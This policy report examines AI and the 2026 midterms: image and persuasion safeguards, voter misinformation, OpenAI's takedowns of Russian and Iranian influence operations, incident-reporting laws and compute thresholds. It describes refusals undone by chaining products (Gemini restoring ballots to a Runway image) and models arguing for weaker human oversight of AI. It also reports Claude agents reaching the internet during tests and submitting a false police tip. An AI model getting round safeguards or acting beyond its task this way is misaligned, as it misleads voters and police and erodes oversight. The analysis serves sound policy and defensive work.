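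The Brennan Center's image tests went much worse. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the team got its instructions for the image tools by asking chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but xAI's Grok wrote all 100, and its response said that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. That list did include helping to build a nuclear bomb, which is good evidence that a safeguard for one risk doesn't automatically cover the other.

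Several of the refusals were also easy to undo. A slower, more deliberate version of ChatGPT refused to forge a Homeland Security memo and offered one with a "fictional" watermark instead, but the fast version removed the watermark on request. A tool from the video company Runway drew someone tampering with the mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The team gave that picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. Each company may have judged its own tool's output acceptable, so a filter that checks only one step can miss a forgery made with two products.

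*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated the image tests in October and found that only one company had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic fakes. When asked again for the Homeland Security memo, its fast version drew a cartoon and its slower version refused. Meta AI had become more permissive and produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

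The improvement at OpenAI may be narrow. Less than a week later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center had asked mostly about fraud in the voting process, and a safeguard that detects fake ballots may miss a fake scandal. A new generator may also lack protections that OpenAI added to an older one.

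Refusals to persuade have similar gaps. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues, from the AI safety group FAR.AI, tested models on topics ranging from harmless opinions to terrorism. Earlier models had refused nearly all direct requests for help with a crime, but many readily agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused on extreme topics, but they refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI. The last topic relates directly to loss of control, since a model that will argue for weaker oversight on request could help someone persuade the people responsible for that oversight.

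The same tests show that refusals can depend heavily on settings unrelated to the request. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade people on clearly harmful topics about 90% of the time when it reasoned briefly, and about 25% when it reasoned at length. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero in both cases. This result and the ChatGPT memo are reasons to test every version and setting of a product, for weapons as well as for elections. The result also favours separate classifiers, which can apply the same standard however long the main model reasons.

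### What refusals cost voters

A company could avoid misleading voters by refusing all questions about elections. Google came close in 2024, when Gemini declined most election questions and suggested a web search. Tests before the 2026 midterms show why that policy is attractive. Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, put real voters' questions to seven AI tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the October results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

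Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

ChatGPT got one answer in ten wrong, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and Claude one in three. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic told McQue that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the ordinary website. In separate tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers, which CyberScoop reported in August, the States United Democracy Center found that AI companies had reduced their errors on basic voting questions but still fell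 short in important ways.

These mistakes can happen without a manipulator, so better detection of malicious users would not prevent them. A blanket refusal would prevent them, but it would also stop chatbots from correcting false claims about fraud, which they do consistently. Norden told Hendrix that chatbots often praise the patriotism of a user who suspects fraud before presenting the facts, and that research suggests this works better than scorn. Half of the answers in the Brennan Center's study contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, but a voter who gets no answer may turn to a source that confirms the false claim.

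A better policy is to refuse much less and send voters to their election office for dates, polling places and rules. The company can still refuse to tell people whom to vote for. NPR's journalists found that four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed, so the companies that train them could influence many voters at once.

Weapons filters also hinder legitimate users, mainly scientists, but a company can check that someone works at a real laboratory and then relax the filter for that person. A company couldn't sensibly check everyone with a legitimate interest in election information, because that includes every citizen.

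### What investigators found in 2026

The best recent evidence on monitoring is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026), which describes two groups of accounts the company had banned, one in Russia and one in Iran.

The Russian group ran a fake think tank called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings, some of which circulated widely enough that officials denied them.

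Most of the time, though, the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. A filter would have been useless here, because a request to tidy up a progress report looks innocent. But OpenAI learned far more from the reports than it could have from the propaganda, because the reports described the schemes and their supposed results. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that this "helped get them caught".

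OpenAI has sometimes learned about influence operations by luck, because the people running them used ChatGPT for internal paperwork. KPBS (2025) reported that a Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to write a performance review of its own work, which closely matched its behaviour on social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of Chinese models on local computers. The refusal may not have prevented anything, but the reports revealed a much larger programme than the original request had.

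Investigators may learn more about an influence operation if they watch an account for a while before banning it. Finding the rest of the network is usually worth allowing a few more weeks of posts. A company could not take the same chance with someone who seemed close to making a pathogen, so it would have to block that person at once and investigate afterwards. One team can handle both risks, but it needs different rules for when to act on each.

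The Iranian group relied on AI more for its propaganda. It invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished, mostly on the US-Iran conflict. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The group also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies. Its earliest known article dated from July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans. With a similar delay, an operation that began during an election campaign would keep running until well after the vote.

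OpenAI rates the impact of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company. A Category One operation stays on a single platform and reaches no new audience. The middle categories cover operations that spread across platforms and into the news media. An operation reaches Category Five when a celebrity or politician amplifies its message, and Category Six when it brings about a policy change or a call for violence.

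The Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs had almost no audience, and OpenAI rated them Category One. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian think tank's operators reached Category Five, which OpenAI had never seen in an operation it disrupted. The operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report on one event, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

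The scale measures how far a message travels, not how many people it persuades. A single politician's reaction can also lift an otherwise obscure operation to Category Five. Much of the evidence comes from the operators themselves, who wanted to impress their bosses and, as NPR notes, took credit for events they had not caused. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but finds it unclear whether they change public opinion.

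A small use of AI can still lead investigators to a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a few AI-written social media posts in English and German. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose index ranked countries by "sovereignty" and favored Russia. Investigators checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that the institute's site listed at least three of the council's experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI's models did not generate the articles or the index, so a filter on those models could not have stopped them.

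Organisations also need to share leads, because an AI company sees the drafts while a social network sees the posts. Nimmo said in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) that his team could link a set of tweets to articles on Latin American news sites only because it had seen how the operators used AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* credits years of detailed reports by platforms and independent researchers with making the company's own investigations possible.

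In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas for clients in several countries. Claude wrote some of the text and decided when each account should comment, like or share, so a filter on political content would have missed some of this activity. In January 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the Gemini use by influence operations they had identified. The same report covered government-backed hackers, which shows that one investigative team can work on both influence operations and hacking.

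These reports cover only the operations that a company caught and chose to describe. Operations that used the model carelessly, for instance by pasting in their internal reports, are probably overrepresented. None of the cases described here involved anyone seeking a biological weapon, so they are weak evidence of how well the same monitoring would find such a person.

### Why software can't make the decision alone

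Weapon-seekers and influence operators are both very rare among a popular chatbot's users, so even an excellent detector is unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 million accounts, of which 100 belong to weapon-seekers and 1,000 to influence operators. It has a separate detector for each group, which flags 99% of that group's accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other accounts.

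| | Weapon-seekers | Influence operators |
|---|---|---|
| Real offenders | 100 | 1,000 |
| Offenders flagged | 99 | 990 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |

Each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of almost 100 million innocent accounts, which is almost 100,000 false alarms. If the company banned everyone the detectors flagged, it would ban about 200,000 innocent people to remove 1,089 offenders. Many of the innocent people flagged by the weapons detector would be biologists and students, and many flagged by the influence-operations detector would be campaign workers, activists and translators.

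Companies therefore need to examine each flagged account more closely before they punish anyone. At ten minutes per account, human reviewers would need about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working full-time for a year. A second automatic check of the whole account could reduce the load. If it still flagged 99% of the real offenders and cleared 99% of the innocent, about 1,100 accounts would remain in the weapons group and 2,000 in the influence group. Real offenders would make up one in 11 of the weapons group and half of the influence group. The same staff could then spend more than ten hours on each account. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag anyone who writes about viruses, the second will clear far fewer innocent biologists.

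A company needs less certainty to block a single answer than to ban an account. It can reasonably let software block answers about pathogens even when most of the people affected are innocent, because a biologist who loses one answer can appeal or ask a colleague, while a missed weapon-seeker might contribute to thousands of deaths. The same policy for political writing would obstruct about 100 honest users for each person running an influence operation, usually to prevent posts that few people would have read.

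Influence operations are easier to catch in one respect, because they usually need many accounts and each one is another chance of discovery. If a detector had a 20% chance of noticing each account, it would have about a 99% chance of noticing at least one in an operation with 20 accounts (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99), but an 80% chance of missing a weapon-seeker with one account. After finding one of the operation's accounts, investigators could use shared prompts or login details to look for the others. The calculation assumes that each account's chance of detection is independent, so it overstates the chance of catching operators who avoid the same mistake on every account.

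### Privacy, political speech and government access

The signs of an influence operation also fit people with good reasons to hide their identity. An exiled Russian journalist might connect through a VPN, write prompts in Russian, ask for posts in English and publish them under another name. Anonymous political writing is usually legal, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects anonymous campaign leaflets. Investigators therefore need evidence of deception beyond a political opinion and a hidden name, such as one person posing as many or a government posing as private citizens.

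Even people who are never flagged may write less freely if they expect someone to read their conversations. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. The same caution could keep voters from asking a chatbot about abortion or immigration. Monitoring for requests about dangerous pathogens would worry some biologists, but it would affect political life much less.

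Companies also have a stake in some of the campaigns they investigate. OpenAI, which needs data centres, investigated a campaign that criticised them. It also linked the campaign about tariffs to accounts that accused ChatGPT of leaking user data, a claim it called entirely false. OpenAI gave examples of the posts and acknowledged that public concern about energy prices was genuine, which makes its findings more credible. But outsiders cannot see the prompts or check whether OpenAI pursues covert campaigns in its favour as energetically.

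Conversations that a company keeps for safety can serve other purposes later. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, an order that lasted until September. A government that wanted to find its critics could seek the same kind of records, including drafts of leaflets and questions about protests. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the US Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for them, but that ruling does not protect users in countries without independent courts. Political monitoring could therefore reduce foreign manipulation while making extreme concentration of power more likely.

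Supporters of monitoring can reply that companies don't need to read everyone's conversations. Companies can delete most records quickly, limit which employees see the rest and require a legal order before giving them to a government. They can also analyse conversations in groups. In Anthropic's Clio system, which the company described in December 2024, a model summarises each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Analysts see only descriptions of the remaining groups. Anthropic used Clio to watch for misuse around the 2024 US election, and it also helped the company find a network of accounts producing spam.

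Software that groups similar conversations and discards small groups to protect privacy is better at catching influence operations than at catching weapon-seekers. Two hundred accounts that ask for similar comments about a candidate form a visible group, but the software discards a single person's questions about a pathogen. To find that person, a company has to scan individual conversations, so the strongest privacy protection is available mainly for the less deadly risk. Even with influence operations, the method protects privacy only during the search. Someone still has to open the suspicious accounts before banning them, so the company needs a rule on how much evidence justifies reading a stranger's political writing.

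## Would incident reporting rules cover both kinds of harm?

Some laws and codes now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but each defines the term differently. Most of the definitions centre on deaths, injuries and stolen or uncontrolled models, so a developer that discovered a large influence operation during an election campaign might have no clear duty to report it.

### Fast warnings and slow investigations

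Incident reports can warn other people in time to protect themselves, help investigators find causes, and reveal trends that no single company can see. In an election, timely warning matters most. In October 2024 a video seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up mail ballots cast for Donald Trump. County officials called it fake the same day. The next day the FBI, ODNI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect election systems, attributed it to Russia. If the agencies had taken two weeks longer, they would have announced this after the vote.

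The Russian think tank that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 also released a false recording during anti-government protests in Bolivia that May, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. In the recording, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. OpenAI's public account came five months later, soon enough to help researchers but too late for residents deciding whether to believe the recording.

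Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, often take much longer to investigate. After finding signs that its Claude models had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic began a review on July 23, 2026, and stopped all the tests that day. It disclosed three incidents a week later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some relevant ones. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

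All four incidents had the same cause. An outside partner had built tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. A final report due within a week would have omitted the January incident, the earliest of the four. Reporting rules therefore need to require a quick first notice and a much later explanation.

### What the rules require

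The EU code of practice covers reporting of both kinds of harm. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that has signed the code sends its first report to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for that report depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
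| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must then submit a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the resolution.

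Election manipulation would most naturally count as an infringement of fundamental rights, the category with the longest reporting deadline. The fake video about James Talarico appeared on October 20, 2026, two weeks before the vote. If a similar video had appeared two weeks before a European election, a developer that learned of its model's role immediately could have met the deadline by reporting the day after polls closed.

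California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
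- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Reports will go to the state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident, but the amendments they agreed with Hochul brought the law close to California's.

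Voluntary databases accept a much wider range of cases. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, whose editors rely mainly on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers press reports automatically. Both can include deepfakes of candidates as well as fatal accidents. They are useful for spotting trends, but they seldom record an incident before journalists report it.

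In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares it to a nuclear hotline and quotes both governments' announcements. The agreed text is one sentence establishing "a bilateral communication channel". It doesn't define an incident, name an operator or set a deadline. The channel could help if one country's AI system caused damage in the other and the victim mistook it for an attack. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell when either government would have to use the channel.

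### Three cases under each regime

The Russian think tank and a false tip to the Philadelphia police are real cases. The third, a theft of model weights, is hypothetical.

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, 2026, it filled in a form on a police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the department's complaint about the delay.

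| Regime | Russian think tank | False police tip | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Probably no report; 15 days, to the AI Office, if it infringed EU rights obligations | Probably no report, because it was a near miss | Report to the AI Office within 5 days |
| California | No report | Almost certainly no report | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but only if death or injury results |
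| New York, from 2027 | No report | Almost certainly no report | Probably the same condition as California; 72 hours, to the state |
| Voluntary databases | Optional, no deadline | Optional, no deadline | Optional, no deadline |
| US–China channel | No known duty | No known duty | No known duty |

The think tank is the hardest case under the EU code. Its operators worked mainly in Latin America, and it is unclear whether the code covers harm to people outside the EU, or whose obligation a covert campaign would breach, since EU law places few direct duties on foreign propagandists. There is a stronger case for reporting the other Russian operation, the International Burke Institute, because it targeted Germany and France and misused real academics' names, which may have broken data protection law. But its operators used OpenAI's models mainly to write posts promoting the institute, along with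 some German-language posts criticising Ukraine, the EU and the German government. The AI Office would have to decide whether that was enough involvement, given that the code also covers indirect contributions.

The police tip caused little harm, and the EU code doesn't require a separate report for a near miss. Companies only need to provide data on near misses when they report a related serious incident. Haiku 4.5 may also be too small for the code, which covers only the most advanced models. California's closest category covers models that deceive their developer, but this model misled a police website. Even if the incident had been reportable, the 81-day delay would not necessarily have broken a deadline, because under both sets of rules the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, not from when the model acts.

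The regimes differ most on stolen weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the company would have to report the theft within five days in Europe, but in California only once someone was hurt. Companies that haven't signed the European code, such as Meta, may not have to report it in Europe either. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident lists harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, so a non-signatory could argue that a theft with no victims yet doesn't qualify. The US–China channel might be useful if criminals stole the weights, but much less so if one government suspected the other.

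In both real cases, the companies did more than these rules clearly required. OpenAI published its findings and, according to Bot Mutiny, shared them with the relevant authorities. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes notifying each government agency involved and briefing the White House. That is encouraging, but a company under more commercial or political pressure might have told nobody.

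### Who passes on a warning about an election?

A quick report also needs a recipient who can check it and alert election offices. The US government has since dismantled much of the system that did this in 2024.

| Unit or partnership | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and warned their targets | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
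| CISA's work on election disinformation | Helped officials respond to false claims about voting | CISA put the staff on leave in February 2025 |
| Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center | Let election offices exchange warnings about cyberattacks | CISA ended its funding in early 2025 |
| State Department office on foreign information manipulation | Tracked foreign propaganda abroad | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 |
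| ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated intelligence on foreign influence | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced in August 2025 that she would break it up and move its core work elsewhere |

Bondi said ending the task force would free staff for more urgent work and prevent abuses of prosecutors' power. Many Republicans also believed CISA had pressed social media companies to suppress lawful opinions. The concern about government pressure on speech is legitimate, but a narrower rule could have addressed it. Agencies could tell platforms and the public who is behind an account without asking anyone to remove its posts.

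State officials of both parties had asked the federal government to keep its threat briefings and security checks. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026), sources describe weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners before the midterms. State officials were losing this help just as AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce.

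Lost trust also discourages reporting. In June 2025 hackers replaced candidates' photographs on an Arizona election website with pictures of Iran's late leader Ayatollah Khomeini. Adrian Fontes, the Democrat who runs the state's elections, said CISA had been a reliable partner until 2024 but had since become politicised and weakened. His office did not ask it for help. If other states don't report attacks to CISA either, it can't warn anyone else about them.

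Private researchers filled part of the gap in 2026, for example by tracing the Talarico video to Russia. But they can't read classified intelligence or force a company to hand over records, and a county clerk may never have heard of them. Nobody has measured whether slower or less authoritative warnings changed any votes.

### Objections and ways to answer them

One objection is that companies would send regulators too many trivial reports. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but the whole search found only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. A rule that required a report for every flag would have produced 2.3 million reports for each real incident. Regulators can avoid this by requiring individual reports only after a person has confirmed a serious suspicion, and by letting companies submit near misses in batches.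 The EU code already allows a company to combine similar incidents in one report.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy. Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites Claude had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But voluntary disclosure lets a company choose which questions to answer. Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic about the July incidents, including whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before the review began. Anthropic did not address that question in its first reply, and the office repeated it in a follow-up letter. A regulator could receive the full answer in confidence and publish a summary. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to release anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

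Lawyers may advise a company to say little if a report could help someone sue it. The EU code states that reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing", but that wouldn't stop a plaintiff from using the facts. Aviation offers stronger protection. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, removed the names and shared the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

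AI regulators could copy the limited protection from penalties more easily than the anonymity. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so even a vague description of an incident could identify the developer. Individual employees would be easier to protect, and they may know about near misses that their managers would prefer not to report.

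Publicity can also give a failed influence operation a larger audience. Johnson notes that the articles the Iranian group placed under invented bylines often attracted few comments or reactions. An official warning about each one might have reached more people than the articles did. A private report to election officials avoids this problem and lets them decide whether the public needs to know.

Canada separates those two decisions. Since 2019 a panel of five senior civil servants has decided whether a threat during a federal election is serious enough to announce, so that politicians seeking re-election don't have to. The panel announced nothing in 2019 or 2021, and a public inquiry later examined whether voters should have been told more about suspected foreign interference. In 2025 officials told the public about a campaign on the Chinese app WeChat about Mark Carney, the Liberal leader,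 but did not declare that it threatened the election as a whole.

### One desk and two teams

A single intake desk could take reports of both kinds of harm if a separate team responded to each. Companies would use one form and one secure channel, and employees and members of the public would need only one address. OpenAI already does something similar internally, with one plan for many kinds of AI safety incident and another for cybersecurity. Staff then work out which cases the law requires them to report.

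The election team would need people who know the local politics and language and can reach election offices and platforms within hours. Europe's disinformation code provides part of this through a rapid response system, which fact-checkers use to alert platforms to urgent content around elections. The other team would need engineers who can preserve logs, check whether other developers have the same flaw, and spend months investigating the cause.

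Some incidents would need both election officials and safety researchers. Anthropic's October report describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. If an AI agent did that on a voter registration site, election officials would have to find and remove the false entries before voting began, and safety researchers would need to know why the agent hadn't stopped. If the two groups had separate reporting desks, the officials might treat the incident as spam and the researchers might never hear of it.

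The desk would have to sort reports by how soon harm could occur as well as by how many people might die. Otherwise election interference would usually come last, as it does in the EU code's deadlines. One possible rule is a 24-hour deadline for reporting any confirmed operation aimed at voters in the month before an election. The first notice could be only a few lines. The rule for stolen model weights could copy the EU's five-day deadline and apply even if no one has been hurt.

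Political control is a greater danger for the election team. A team run by the national government would be the first to learn of operations that help or hurt the governing party, whose leaders could delay inconvenient warnings. Companies could reduce that danger by sending election reports to state or regional election officials at the same time. Reports of stolen weights should go to far fewer people, because a detailed account of how the thieves got in could help others repeat the theft.

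## Do controls on computing power protect elections?

Compute governance, in which governments set rules for the chips and computing power behind AI, may slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, but it does little for elections. Governments regulate hardware because it is easier to count and locate than software, and AI depends on it. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, and thieves who steal a model's weights still need chips to run it. But a model small enough for a laptop can change people's political opinions, and even a large influence operation needs few chips.

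### The main tools in late 2026

A training threshold is an amount of computation above which a developer has extra duties. Regulators count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies above 10²⁶. Both laws are in force. Models trained with more computation tend to be better at most things, including biology and hacking. Developers can also estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts. This lets regulators pick out the few models most likely to be dangerous without testing every one.

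Export controls limit who can get the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes firms that built data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, targets this business. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

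According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or any other country under a US arms embargo. The limit for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's widely used H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these would take about a year to reach the EU's training threshold.

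Identity checks on cloud customers would catch people who rent computing power under a false name. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the proposal. The November 2026 rule partly overlaps with it, because suppliers and data centres now have to know where their largest customers are headquartered.

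Checks on the chip could make smuggling harder. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can sign, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reported on November 12 that senators were considering the act for their annual defence bill.

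The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia announced tighter export safeguards on November 30.

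Checking what people do with a chip is harder than checking where it is. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model held in their memory, so that inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training. Such records might one day support a treaty against dangerous training runs. They would do little to stop someone in an approved data centre from using an ordinary model to write fake comments about a candidate.

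### A persuasive model far below the thresholds

Training takes roughly six operations for each of a model's parameters and each token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 1/13 of the EU's computing-power threshold and 1/130 of California's. Yet in 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 to 9 percentage points when a second model picked its replies. That was at least as high as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

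The team estimated that ten times as much training computation adds 1.6 points, so getting the same 3-point gain from a bigger model would take nearly 80 times as much (10^(3 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 77), though the true multiple could be anywhere from about 25 to 640. On the central estimate, a model exactly at the EU's threshold would be 1.8 points more persuasive than Llama 3.1 8B without the scoring model, which is less than the gain from choosing among drafts.

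The larger models in the same research also fit the thresholds badly.

| Model | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 × 10²³ | About 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the scoring model | 7.5 × 10²³ | About 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 |

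The two models above California's threshold were less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, which falls below it. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, the team found no reliable link between computation and persuasion. The Llama results come from a separate experiment, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little. The computation figures for the companies' models are estimates by outsiders.

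Thresholds do have one indirect benefit for elections. The developer of a model above the EU's threshold takes on the duties in the code of practice, including assessing harmful manipulation. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it. But that power is of little use against someone who downloads Llama and retrains it in secret. EU guidance treats a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Training Llama 3.1 8B on ten passes over two million tokens of persuasive arguments would take less than a millionth of the EU's threshold, and about one part in 780,000 of the computation Meta used to train the model.

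### Can a small model manage without a large one?

In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 8B reached 9 points only with help from a larger scoring model. Hackenburg and colleagues had trained that model, a version of GPT-4o, through OpenAI's service. GPT-4o is above the EU's threshold, and OpenAI could in principle notice a customer doing this and refuse. Few propagandists have anything like the tens of thousands of conversations that the scoring model was trained on. When the team instead trained the Llama models just to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the gain was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

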